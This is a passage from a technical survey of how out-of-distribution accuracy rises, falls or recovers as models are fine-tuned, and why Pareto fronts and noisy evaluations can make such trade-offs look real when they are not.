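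The same paper reports a broader experiment in which the team trained two Qwen models on worked solutions to maths problems and tested them on science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness. The "best checkpoint" for both models was the base model, so this time there was no early peak in average OOD score. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 55.26 to 51.11 by the end of SFT, and RL brought it back to 54.64. The smaller model's average fell from 46.36 to 41.98 during SFT and rose to 43.57 after RL. Its instruction-following score fell at every checkpoint in the paper's table, from 54.16 before training to 39.37 after 2,400 steps.

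*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar decline in a model tested every 50 steps. The model's performance on held-out subjects began to drop quickly when its written reasoning peaked in length and started to shorten, and kept dropping as training continued.

### Losses that reverse

A decline in OOD accuracy can also be temporary. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on 20,480 maths problems with long written solutions. After one epoch, Qwen3-14B was much better at maths, but its gains on other subjects were small and some of its scores had fallen, much as earlier studies had found. When they trained for eight epochs, scores on several OOD tests dipped, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3% and instruction following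 from 64.2% to 68.9%, while accuracy on one of the two maths tests rose from 77.8% to 95.1%.

The recovery depended on the data and the model. After the same number of epochs on lower-quality maths solutions, Qwen3-14B scored only 20.4% on coding and slightly below the base model even on maths. InternLM2.5-20B improved at coding and science with the higher-quality data but ended about 4 points worse at following instructions. Resistance to harmful requests got worse even in the runs where reasoning improved.

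Ren and colleagues also looked for the point where more training does harm. With 16 epochs and a learning rate that fell over time, most scores held steady or kept improving. With twice the learning rate and one that did not fall, OOD scores dropped broadly late in training, as did maths scores. A plot of the front alone would not show this kind of overtraining.

Some of the declines in other studies might have reversed with more training. Ren and colleagues found weaker gains on other subjects with a lower learning rate, and *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* reports an SFT learning rate only one-fiftieth of theirs. But that paper's smaller Qwen model was still losing instruction-following accuracy after 2,400 steps, almost four times as many as Ren and colleagues used in their main runs. The length of a model's answers doesn't show which phase a run is in. As answers got shorter,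 OOD scores recovered in Ren and colleagues' runs but fell in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*.

### Gains and losses in robot models

In *VLA-Retain*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They fine-tuned only the part that processes images, using simulated tasks with altered camera positions. They then tested the models on new camera positions (the target) and on six other kinds of disturbance, such as dim lighting, rearranged objects and reworded instructions.

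X-VLA's success rate on the target disturbance rose from 19.6% to 89.0%, while its average over the other six fell by 4.6 percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the target rose from 55.2% to 94.5%, and its average over the others rose by 1.4 percentage points. Across five models and two kinds of target, the average over the other disturbances fell in eight of ten cases, and the size of the gain on the target didn't predict the size of the loss.

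Xu and colleagues tested intermediate checkpoints on a smaller set of 560 episodes, 80 for each disturbance. All changes below are relative to the model before fine-tuning.

| Model | Training steps | Target (pp) | Average of the other six (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 2,000 | +43.8 | −2.7 |
| X-VLA | 4,000 | +58.8 | −2.1 |
| X-VLA | 12,000 | +70.0 | −4.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8,000 | +45.0 | +1.2 |
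| OpenVLA-OFT | 12,000 | +38.8 | +1.9 |

More than half of X-VLA's eventual loss on the other disturbances had occurred by step 2,000, and its next 15 pp gain on the target came with no further loss. Xu and colleagues conclude that target gains and losses elsewhere don't move together. The small reversals are weak evidence for this, since X-VLA's improvement from −2.7 to −2.1 pp is a net change of three episodes out of 480. The contrast between the models is much stronger evidence. Across three seeds, X-VLA lost 4.0, 5.0 and 7.1 pp on the other disturbances, while OpenVLA-OFT gained 1.9, 3.8 and 1.2 pp.

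### Kinds of path

Studies so far have found four main kinds of path, plus the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues reported. The last column of the table assumes that ID accuracy rises throughout training.

| Path | Example | What is on the front |
|---|---|---|
| Both accuracies rise | CIFAR-10 classifiers tested by Miller and colleagues | The last checkpoint |
| OOD accuracy peaks, then falls | LLaMA on the card game | The peak and the checkpoints after it |
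| OOD accuracy falls throughout | The smaller Qwen model on instruction following | The base model and every checkpoint |
| OOD accuracy dips, then passes the base model | Qwen3-14B on coding, tested by Ren and colleagues | The last checkpoint, if OOD accuracy is highest there |
| No clear pattern | Camelyon17, across models | Whichever models happen to score well |

The second and third paths both produce a downward-sloping front, and a reader can tell them apart only if the plot includes the base model and the early checkpoints. The third and fourth paths look the same until the recovery begins, so which one a researcher reports can depend on the length of the run.

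A single run can also follow different paths on different OOD tests. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned one Big Transfer model on ImageNet and found that its effective robustness disappeared on ImageNet-V2 but not on two other OOD image collections. In Onda and colleagues' bird experiment, performance at matching descriptions peaked early, but with other training methods or tests, the peak could come at or after the checkpoint that was best at naming the training classes. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) checks whether OOD tests agree by scoring the same checkpoints on several of them and removing the part of each score that ID performance predicts. Without that step, two OOD scores could rise together only because the model was getting better at its main task.

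## Why can specialising in one task cost accuracy elsewhere?

Some losses of OOD accuracy are unavoidable, because no model could do better on the ID test without doing worse on the OOD test. Others come from how researchers trained the model, and a different model could do well on both tests. Both kinds of loss can appear as the same falling line on a checkpoint plot. Training can lower OOD accuracy in at least four ways: the model may learn cues that mislead it on OOD data, distort useful features from pretraining, memorise wrong labels, or drift away from the base model.

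### When is a trade-off forced?

Take any rule f that gives one answer, f(x), to each input x. With p for probabilities in the ID data and q for those in the OOD data, its accuracies are:

ID accuracy = the sum over all x of p(x) × p(f(x)|x)

OOD accuracy = the sum over all x of q(x) × q(f(x)|x)

The answer to one input doesn't restrict the answer to any other, so the rule that maximises ID accuracy picks the answer with the highest p(y|x) for each input. If p(y|x) = q(y|x) for every input, the same rule also maximises OOD accuracy, however different p(x) and q(x) are. The front of the attainable set is then a single point, and no trade-off is necessary.

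Covariate shift meets this condition by definition, so if a model gets better at recognising cows in pastures and worse at recognising them on beaches, some other model could do well on both.

A trade-off is unavoidable only if the same input occurs in both datasets, its likeliest answer differs between them, and nothing in the input shows which dataset it came from. Suppose one such input makes up 10% of each test. Answer A is right 90% of the time in the ID data and 20% in the OOD data, and answer B is right the rest of the time. Switching from B to A raises ID accuracy by 8 percentage points and lowers OOD accuracy by 6, however long the model is trained.

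In the arithmetic card game, the prompt states the values of the face cards, so one model could follow both the training rule and the OOD rule, and LLaMA did not have to lose OOD accuracy. If the prompt left the values out, the same four cards would often need different formulas in training and in the OOD test, making a trade-off unavoidable.

This argument covers every possible rule, including ones nobody knows how to train a model to follow. A small model may not be able to represent the best rule, and the training data may not contain enough information to find it.

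### Cues that mislead elsewhere

Suppose a program has to tell cows from camels. The animal's shape suggests the right answer 80% of the time everywhere. The background suggests it 90% of the time in the ID data but only 30% of the time in the OOD data. If the program goes by the background on a random share w of the photographs and by shape on the rest, then, in per cent:

ID accuracy = 80(1 − w) + 90w = 80 + 10w

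OOD accuracy = 80(1 − w) + 30w = 80 − 50w

With w = 0 the program scores (80, 80), with w = 0.5 it scores (85, 55), and with w = 1 it scores (90, 30). For each point of ID accuracy it gains, it loses five points of OOD accuracy. If training gradually raises w, every checkpoint is on the Pareto front. Ordinary training favours a higher w because it optimises only for performance on the training distribution.

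Whether the program can avoid this trade-off depends on what other information it receives. Suppose its only inputs are two guesses of "cow" or "camel", one based on the background and one on the shape. Suppose also that the two animals are equally common and the guesses' errors are independent. When the guesses disagree, the background guess is right 69% of the time in the ID data, while the shape guess is right 90% of the time in the OOD data. The best answer for the same input therefore differs between the two datasets, and no program can get above the line from (80, 80) to (90, 30).

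A photograph contains much more information than those two cues, though. A model that used finer details of the animal might be right 95% of the time on both tests, and it would then dominate every point on the line. The line shows the best accuracy possible with those two cues, and the task itself may allow much higher accuracy.

Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in real datasets and proved that such patterns can also arise in linear regression, where the model predicts a number y from a weighted sum of features. Sound features have the same relationship to y in the ID and OOD datasets, apart from random noise. Each spurious feature equals y plus noise, and the amount of that noise differs between the two datasets. The weights minimise the average squared error on ID data.

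Under the theorem, adding another spurious feature always lowers the ID error. It also raises the OOD error if the variance of the feature's noise changes by more than a threshold. The proof assumes that the noise terms are independent, symmetric around zero and rarely extreme, and that every feature affects the prediction.

For example, let y = s + e, where s is a sound feature and e is noise with variance 1. Predicting y from s alone gives an average squared error of 1 on both datasets. Now add a spurious feature z, equal to y plus noise with variance 0.25 in the ID data and 4 in the OOD data. The best weights for the ID data give the prediction 0.2s + 0.8z, and the errors become:

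ID error = 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.20

OOD error = 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 4 = 2.60

Here the spurious feature correlates with the target in the same direction in both datasets, but it is much noisier in the OOD data than the weights allow for. If its variance there were below 1.5, adding the feature would lower the OOD error too. The theorem therefore proves that an inverse relationship is possible, but not that it is common. Teney and colleagues write that the result also holds for classification, although their proof covers only regression.

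### Features that fine-tuning distorts

A model can learn misleading cues even if it starts from random weights. Fine-tuning can also damage the useful features a model already has, which are the numbers its earlier layers compute from an input. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens in image classifiers. To adapt a classifier to new classes, researchers normally replace its last layer, or head, with one that has random weights. They can then train all the layers (full fine-tuning) or only the head (linear probing).

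In full fine-tuning, the damage happens in these steps:

1. The random head gives poor answers at first, so training starts correcting the head and the earlier layers at the same time.
2. In a linear model, each example changes the earlier layers only in the direction of its own input. The features change for inputs like the training data and stay the same in directions that no training example covers.
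3. The head adjusts to the changed features.
4. OOD inputs vary partly in the uncovered directions, where the features are still the old ones, so the new head gives wrong answers.

In an invented example, a model receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained model has one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the head multiplies this feature by v. In every training example x₂ is 0, so training never changes b₂. Any v and b₁ whose product is 1 fit the training data perfectly. If the training steps are very small, v² − b₁² stays constant, so the starting value of v determines where training ends.

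| Head v at the start | Head v at the end | b₁ at the end | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | x₁ + 0.79x₂ |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | x₁ + 1.82x₂ |
| 1, from linear probing | 1 | 1 | x₁ + x₂ |

All three models are perfect on ID data, but only the third predicts correctly when x₂ isn't 0. Stopping the first two runs early wouldn't help, because v rises from 0 to 0.79 in one and falls from 2 to 1.82 in the other, never reaching 1. Kumar and colleagues proved a more general result for two-layer linear models. If the pretrained features are good enough and the OOD data vary in directions missing from the training data, the OOD error stays above a fixed minimum throughout fine-tuning.

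Their remedy is to train the last layer first and then the whole model. The last layer is then already close to a good solution when full training begins, so the features change less. Practitioners had occasionally used this two-step method before, but not to improve OOD accuracy. Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on six ID datasets and ten OOD test sets.

| Method | Average ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
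|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The two-step method dominates the methods in the first two rows, so the apparent trade-off between them wasn't necessary. Early stopping didn't remove the gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the OOD test to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

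The result depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. With a weaker pretrained model, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on one animal dataset both ID (96% to 92%) and OOD (71% to 66%). Full fine-tuning also did better on CIFAR-10.1 (92.3% to 82.7%), which closely resembles the training data. Feature distortion matters less when the shift is this small, which may be why Andreassen and colleagues saw robustness on CIFAR-10.1 fade even when they trained only the final layer.

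The direct evidence for distortion is weaker than the accuracy results. On the animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images only about 13% further than those of OOD images. The two-step method moved both sets of features almost 20 times less than full fine-tuning did, which fits the theory better.

These experiments also compare training methods rather than checkpoints. When fine-tuning starts with a random head, OOD accuracy can rise throughout the run and still end below what linear probing would have achieved, so a plot of that run alone would show no drop in OOD accuracy.

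Boursier and Flammarion (2026) later found a limit to the two-step remedy in a small network that already has all but one of the features it needs (*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*). Linear probing gives the existing features the wrong weights, because they have to make up for the missing one. When the network learns the new feature during full fine-tuning, those weights have to change again, and the old features change with them.

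In an experiment with 20 pretrained features, the two-step method did well for the first few epochs but ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning. Two alternatives needed more epochs but kept the old features almost intact while the network learned the new one. One trains the inner layer much more slowly than the last layer, and the other penalises changes in the inner weights from their pretrained values.

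Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on their animal dataset, where the two-step method beat both a weight penalty and a faster-learning last layer. The difference may come from the tasks. A well-trained head barely needs to change if the pretrained features are already sufficient, but it has to change more if the task requires a new feature. Boursier and Flammarion also measured how well the network kept its old features rather than its accuracy on shifted images, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

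Language models usually keep their pretrained last layer during fine-tuning because they still output words. They have no randomly initialised last layer to start this kind of distortion, so training the last layer first would probably help them less.

### Memorised mistakes

Real datasets contain wrong labels, and large networks can memorise them. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this memorisation can turn the usual positive relationship between ID and OOD accuracy into a negative one. The features that determine an example's true label can't explain a wrong one, so the model has to use irrelevant details, such as a few odd pixels. Relying on those details may lower accuracy only slightly on ID data but much more on shifted data.

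Suppose a linear classifier labels an image "cow" when its score is above zero, and gives a certain cow a score of 0.6. Memorising wrong labels has given the classifier a weight of 0.1 on each of 200 irrelevant features. In the OOD data, each of these features shifts by an average of 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score. The score therefore drops by 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, to about −0.4, and the classifier gets the cow wrong.

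Sanyal and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, with three conditions: the classifier gives the irrelevant features weights that are neither tiny nor huge, the shift pushes against those weights on average, and the ID scores are close enough to zero for the push to flip them. The chance that the shift flips a correct answer is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

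Here n is the number of irrelevant features in use, τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, γ is the strength of the average push, C is the highest ID score, and σ is the random spread of the shift. In the cow example, if C is 0.6 and σ is 0.1, then Γ is 4 and the chance of a wrong answer is at least 98%.

They then tested more than 400 image classifiers on satellite photographs. In 90% of the training examples, the region of the world matched the label in a fixed way, and the team added label noise with a probability of 0.5. The relationship between ID and OOD accuracy depended on whether the models had memorised this noise:

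| Training labels | Fit to the training data | ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positively related |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negatively related |
| Noisy | Imperfect | Positively related, but less strongly than with clean labels |

The models with an imperfect fit included narrower networks, models whose training the team stopped early, and models trained with stronger regularisation, which discourages large weights. Early stopping therefore helps restore the positive relationship, though not fully. When the team removed the link between region and label but kept the noise, ID and OOD accuracy were almost unrelated, so the negative relationship needed both the noise and the misleading cue. In a similar experiment with coloured digits, the relationship was positive at low noise and negative at high noise.

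Sanyal and colleagues conclude that misleading cues without label noise did not reverse the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy in their data. This does not hold in general, because Teney and colleagues' theorem involves no memorisation.

More training data can make the problem worse. In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. With clean labels, both rose. However, the team designed the shift in this simulation to work against each trained model's weights. ID and OOD accuracy were clearly negatively related when the shift was within 45 degrees of the most harmful direction, but the relationship turned positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. With 299 features, a random shift would nearly always be about 80 to 100 degrees from that direction, so an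 ordinary shift is unlikely to line up with the weights unless something causes it to.

### Drifting away from the base model

A model can also forget things that its new training data never contradict. Shenfeld and colleagues link this forgetting to how far the model's output probabilities move from the base model's, as measured by KL divergence. But a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model has lost an ability or just stopped using it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial language to distinguish the two cases in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*.

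In this language, fixed rules expand each symbol into shorter units. Each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, much as a sentence can open with different kinds of phrase. The team pretrained small language models on the whole language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the expansions, such as three out of six, so the models had nothing new to learn during fine-tuning.

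The models quickly stopped producing the deleted options, whose share of the output fell from about half to almost zero. The options for the smallest units disappeared first. But the models could still interpret deleted options in their input. When one appeared earlier in a text, its internal representation was almost the same as that of an allowed equivalent, and predictions of what came next stayed close to the best possible. The representations diverged and these predictions got worse only after many times more training.

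The time until the models stopped using an option was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until they stopped understanding it was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first time and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues attribute the slower loss of understanding to random noise in the weight updates. If every step of size η goes in the same direction, covering a distance d takes d/η steps. If the steps go in random directions, n of them typically cover a distance of about η√n, so covering d takes about (d/η)² steps.

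Only the faster loss was unavoidable. The probabilities of what follows the same opening words differ between the full and restricted languages, so a model can't predict both perfectly. In the slower loss, the model stopped understanding texts that contained deleted options. Those texts never occurred in the fine-tuning data, so fitting the data didn't require this loss. A pull towards the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it, while weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights, made it happen sooner.

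Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. If larger models behave the same way, an early fall in OOD accuracy may often be reversible. That would fit the recoveries Ren and colleagues saw with longer training, although they didn't test this explanation.

### What more data, a larger model or a different objective could fix

More data from the same source won't remove a misleading cue, because the background will still predict the correct label 90% of the time. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, owes its robustness to the make-up of its training data rather than the amount, according to a study cited by Teney and colleagues. Feature distortion persisted in training sets from 20,000 to over a million images. But different data can help. Photographs from more places make the background a less useful cue, corrected labels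 leave fewer mistakes to memorise, and examples from earlier tasks help the model retain those tasks.

A larger model helps if the original is too small to represent a rule that works on both tests. But the extra size doesn't make it less likely to rely on a misleading cue, and it gives the model more capacity to memorise wrong labels. Better pretraining doesn't prevent fine-tuning from distorting the pretrained features either. Kumar and colleagues found that linear probing's OOD advantage over full fine-tuning grew as those features improved.

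Changing the training objective can address more of these problems. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights limits distortion and slow drift, but Boursier and Flammarion warn that it can also stop the model from making changes the new task needs. Regularisation can reduce memorisation of wrong labels.

Misleading cues are harder, because the objective has to separate them from the reliable ones. One approach, invariant risk minimisation, uses training data from several known sources, such as different farms, and looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every source. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) examines a case with two cues. The first is right 90% of the time in both training sources, while the second is right 89% of the time in one source and 60% in the other. Invariant risk minimisation should use only the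 first cue.

The exact requirement is hard to compute, so researchers usually replace it with a penalty. Chen and colleagues showed that this can fail. In their example, an unintended model satisfies the penalty as well as the intended one and has a lower training loss. It therefore dominates the intended model, and no weighting of the two goals will select the intended one. Adding a third goal, that the loss should vary little between sources, puts the intended model back on the front. They proved that this works for every two-cue problem of the same form.

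Even a perfect objective of this kind can't remove a forced trade-off. If the program receives only the two verdicts on shape and background, ignoring the background takes it to (80, 80), which is one end of the same line. To reach something like (90, 80), it would need more information, such as finer detail about the animal or the photograph's location.

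## Does a falling front show a real trade-off?

Every Pareto front with two or more distinct points falls from left to right, because a point that matched or beat another on both axes would dominate it. This is true no matter how the two accuracies are related, so a front's downward slope is not evidence of a trade-off.

Here are two invented runs, with ID accuracy first in each pair.

| Run | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
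|---|---|---|
| A | (90, 70) | (92, 75) |
| B | (93, 60) | (95, 65) |

ID and OOD accuracy both rose in both runs. But if someone plots the runs together, the front consists of the two late checkpoints, and it looks as if gaining 3 percentage points of ID accuracy means losing 10 points of OOD accuracy.

### How chance fills a front

Suppose n checkpoints have ID and OOD accuracies that are completely unrelated, with no ties. Go through them from the highest ID accuracy to the lowest. The k-th checkpoint is on the front only if its OOD accuracy is higher than that of all the checkpoints before it. Since OOD accuracy has nothing to do with the order, each of the first k checkpoints is equally likely to have the highest value, so the chance that it is the k-th is 1/k. Adding these chances gives:

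expected number on the front = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

For 20 checkpoints the sum is about 3.6. For n checkpoints, the variance of the number of points on the front is the sum minus (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²). Bai, Chao and colleagues (1998), in *On the Variance of the Number of Maxima in Random Vectors*, trace the study of such points to a 1966 article by Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel. They also note that counting the points on the front is the same problem as counting records in a random sequence, such as the years that set a new high in a series of unrelated rainfall totals.

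| Unrelated checkpoints | Expected number on the front | Standard deviation | Chance of only one point on the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 20% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 20 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 5% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 1% |

The last column is 1/n, because the front has a single point only when the same checkpoint is best on both axes. With 20 unrelated checkpoints, the front would fall 95% of the time.

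Díaz and Golin (2018) note in *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* that the formula holds for any two independent coordinates. If the coordinates aren't independent, the number of points on the front depends on the shape of the cloud. For points spread evenly over a disc, it grows with the square root of n, much faster than the sum above. They also proved that adding random errors as large as the cloud itself makes a disc's front grow more slowly, roughly as n^(2/7), but can make a square's front grow faster, as n^(1/4). So the number of points on a front isn't a good test for a trade-off either.

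Real checkpoints are related because each one continues from the last, and both accuracies often rise early on. But many runs level off. Suppose both accuracies rise for ten checkpoints and then stay the same for ten more. The last ten are equally good, but independent errors in their scores would put about 2.9 of them on the front on average. These points would look like a short falling line in the top right corner of the plot.

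One set of scores in *Paritok-4B* (Shi and Chen, 2026) could be of this kind. The paper's model shortens code and program output before a larger model reads them. Shi and Chen tested the last five checkpoints on 100 OOD texts, measuring how much text was left and how closely it matched the version written by the larger model that had supplied the training examples. Three of the five checkpoints are on the Pareto front for these two measures, while chance alone would put 2.3 there on average. Shi and Chen describe the checkpoints from step 2,000 to 2,400 as nearly equivalent.

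### The error in a single accuracy

A test contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, which gives the usual standard error of a proportion. For accuracy p on m questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/m)

With an accuracy of p = 0.7 on m = 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.21/500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 66% to 74%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

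The formula assumes the questions are independent. Some reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and some multilingual tests repeat each question in many languages, so a model that fails one question in a group often fails the others. Miller's correction treats each group as one sampled unit. It raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, a multilingual maths test. An OOD test built from a few sentence templates, or from the images of a few patients, needs the same correction.

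### Why checkpoints need paired comparisons

Checkpoints are normally tested on the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so much of that error cancels when you subtract one from the other. The standard error of the difference is then smaller than it would be if the checkpoints were tested on different questions, where it would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 2.9 pp for two accuracies near 70% on 500 questions each.

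A paired comparison takes account of this by looking at the questions on which the two checkpoints disagree. If only the first checkpoint is right on b questions and only the second is right on c, then:

difference = (b − c)/m

paired standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/m) / m

Suppose the first checkpoint gets 350 of 500 questions right and the second gets 335, a fall of 3 pp.

| Comparison | Only the first is right | Only the second is right | Standard error (pp) | Difference in standard errors |
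|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | Not used | Not used | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Paired, frequent disagreement | 65 | 50 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Paired, rare disagreement | 25 | 10 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Only the last row passes the conventional threshold of 1.96. For small counts, the exact McNemar test can be used instead, and it doesn't need a standard error. If the two checkpoints were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would happen 1.7% of the time. Shi and Chen used this test to check whether compression harmed a coding model on 300 software problems. The model solved 30 problems only with the full text and 17 only with the compressed text. If compression made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen 7.9% of the time.

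Sida Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On many tests with one answer per question, the paired standard error of the difference in accuracy between two models was about the same as the standard error of one model's accuracy. By this rule of thumb, at 70% accuracy on 500 questions, OOD accuracy would have to fall by more than about 4 pp to stand out from the noise. Neighbouring checkpoints may agree more often than two separate models do, and then a smaller fall would be enough.

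On the arithmetic card game, LLaMA's accuracy falls by 2.7 standard errors from its best SFT checkpoint to its last, even in an unpaired comparison, while Qwen's falls by only 0.7.

### What a smooth training curve hides

A reader might trust a fall in OOD accuracy because the curve is smooth. Wang explains why that isn't enough by splitting the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

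Prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, while data variance comes from the choice of questions. Every checkpoint on a training curve is tested on the same questions, so none of the fluctuation along the curve comes from data variance.

In Wang's example, model A is right on 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and model B on 52. Each gives the same answers every time, so B would come out ahead whenever the test was repeated. But the number of right answers has a standard deviation of 5 from one set of questions to the next, so B's lead of 2 is weak evidence that B would do better on other questions.

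Wang also analysed two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using a test of 500 real software repairs. Run B scored higher than run A at every step. The difference was not meaningful in an unpaired analysis, but in a paired one B led by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each question's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging helped this much because the standard error from prediction noise in these runs was about six times that from data noise. But it would also blur a peak in OOD accuracy that lasted only one or two checkpoints.

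The alternative is to have each checkpoint answer every question several times. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, and adding more answers can reduce it by at most two-thirds in total. Greedy decoding makes the answers repeatable, but it doesn't necessarily make the score more precise. In a similar example with true-or-false questions, greedy decoding makes every question a certain success or a certain failure. The total variance stays the same, but all of it is now data variance, which repeated answers can't reduce.

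### How much chance in training changes OOD accuracy

Even a perfect test of one run would not show whether another run would behave the same way. For ID accuracy, the differences between seeds can be almost entirely test noise. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers for each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 pp. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 pp better than average on the other, so their advantage on the first half was mostly chance.

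Two exceptions matter for checkpoint plots. After short training, runs that did well on one half of the test data also tended to do well on the other, so early checkpoints from different seeds can truly differ in quality. The differences between fully trained runs were also real when the test data came from a shifted distribution.

The spread between seeds can't replace the standard error of a test. Accuracy in Jordan's longest runs had a standard deviation of 0.15 pp across seeds, while the standard error formula gives 0.23 pp for 10,000 test images at 94.4% accuracy. The spread is smaller because all the runs were tested on the same images.

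McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had already shown how large the OOD differences can be. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. ID accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run. They measured OOD accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that cause errors in models relying on shortcuts such as word overlap. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with swapped subjects and objects like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

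Accuracy was fairly consistent in five of the six main HANS categories, but in the sixth, where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer, it ranged from 5% to 55%. Plotting these 100 runs would give a narrow vertical strip. A reader could easily infer from its front that gaining half a point of ID accuracy means losing 30 points of OOD accuracy, even though the ID differences might be only noise.

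The choice of training examples matters as well. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models of seven sizes on as few as 16 examples, drawing a new set for each of ten runs. OOD accuracy on HANS again varied widely between runs, and it also depended on which checkpoint they kept. Only the largest models did well on HANS when they kept the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy, but smaller models did well too when they kept the one with the best OOD accuracy. Checkpoints differed so much that 50 HANS examples were enough to tell good ones from bad ones. Shi and Chen had twice as many test examples, but their five checkpoints scored within 3 points of each other in deciding which texts to drop, and the 95% interval for a single checkpoint ran from 39% to 59%.

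More recent results show that the effect of seeds depends on the test. Wang compared pairs of training runs that differed only in their seeds. On one question-answering test, more of the pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, but fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text. A researcher therefore can't assume that the seed variation measured on one OOD test applies to another.

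### A trade-off within runs: the Camelyon17 experiment

Teney and colleagues looked for falling OOD accuracy within individual networks instead of along a front. They used Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals on which other researchers had found no clear pattern. The dataset's creators had pretrained ten copies of an image network with different seeds. For each copy, Teney and colleagues retrained only the last layer, starting from random weights, with ten seeds and for 1 to 10 epochs. This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 classifiers.

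In separate plots for each pretrained network, the retraining seed made little difference, but varying the number of epochs produced an inverse relationship between ID and OOD accuracy in nearly all the networks. ID accuracy varied only slightly, and in some networks the pattern was visible only after zooming in on the plot.

To cover a wider range, they also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features as others in the group. The falling pattern was then much easier to see, although it still did not appear in every network. Some plots also had a rising part, where both accuracies improved until OOD accuracy peaked.

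The inverse relationship disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for 10 epochs and put all ten networks in one plot. The points formed a vertical strip, with similar ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies. A large study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues had found the same shape on this dataset and reported no trade-off.

Fixing the number of epochs removed the variable that had produced the pattern, and pooling the networks added large differences in overall OOD accuracy. Because the plots differ in both ways, comparing them doesn't show how much each change contributed, but it does show that a common way of plotting finished models can miss a trade-off that occurs during training.

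The experiment is better evidence than a falling front because the pattern recurred in separately pretrained networks. Its main weakness is that Teney and colleagues judged the pattern by eye. They also tested all the networks on the same images, so repeating the training couldn't show how much the result depends on those images.

They also recorded both accuracies after every epoch on five other datasets, with ten seeds for each method. On some of these datasets, "OOD accuracy" meant accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples rather than average accuracy.

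| Dataset | Task | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Sort abstracts from a later period into 172 subjects | Clear inverse pattern |
| Waterbirds | Name the type of bird when the usual background is reversed | Inverse pattern |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments about different groups of people | Inverse with full fine-tuning, minimal when only the last layer was trained |
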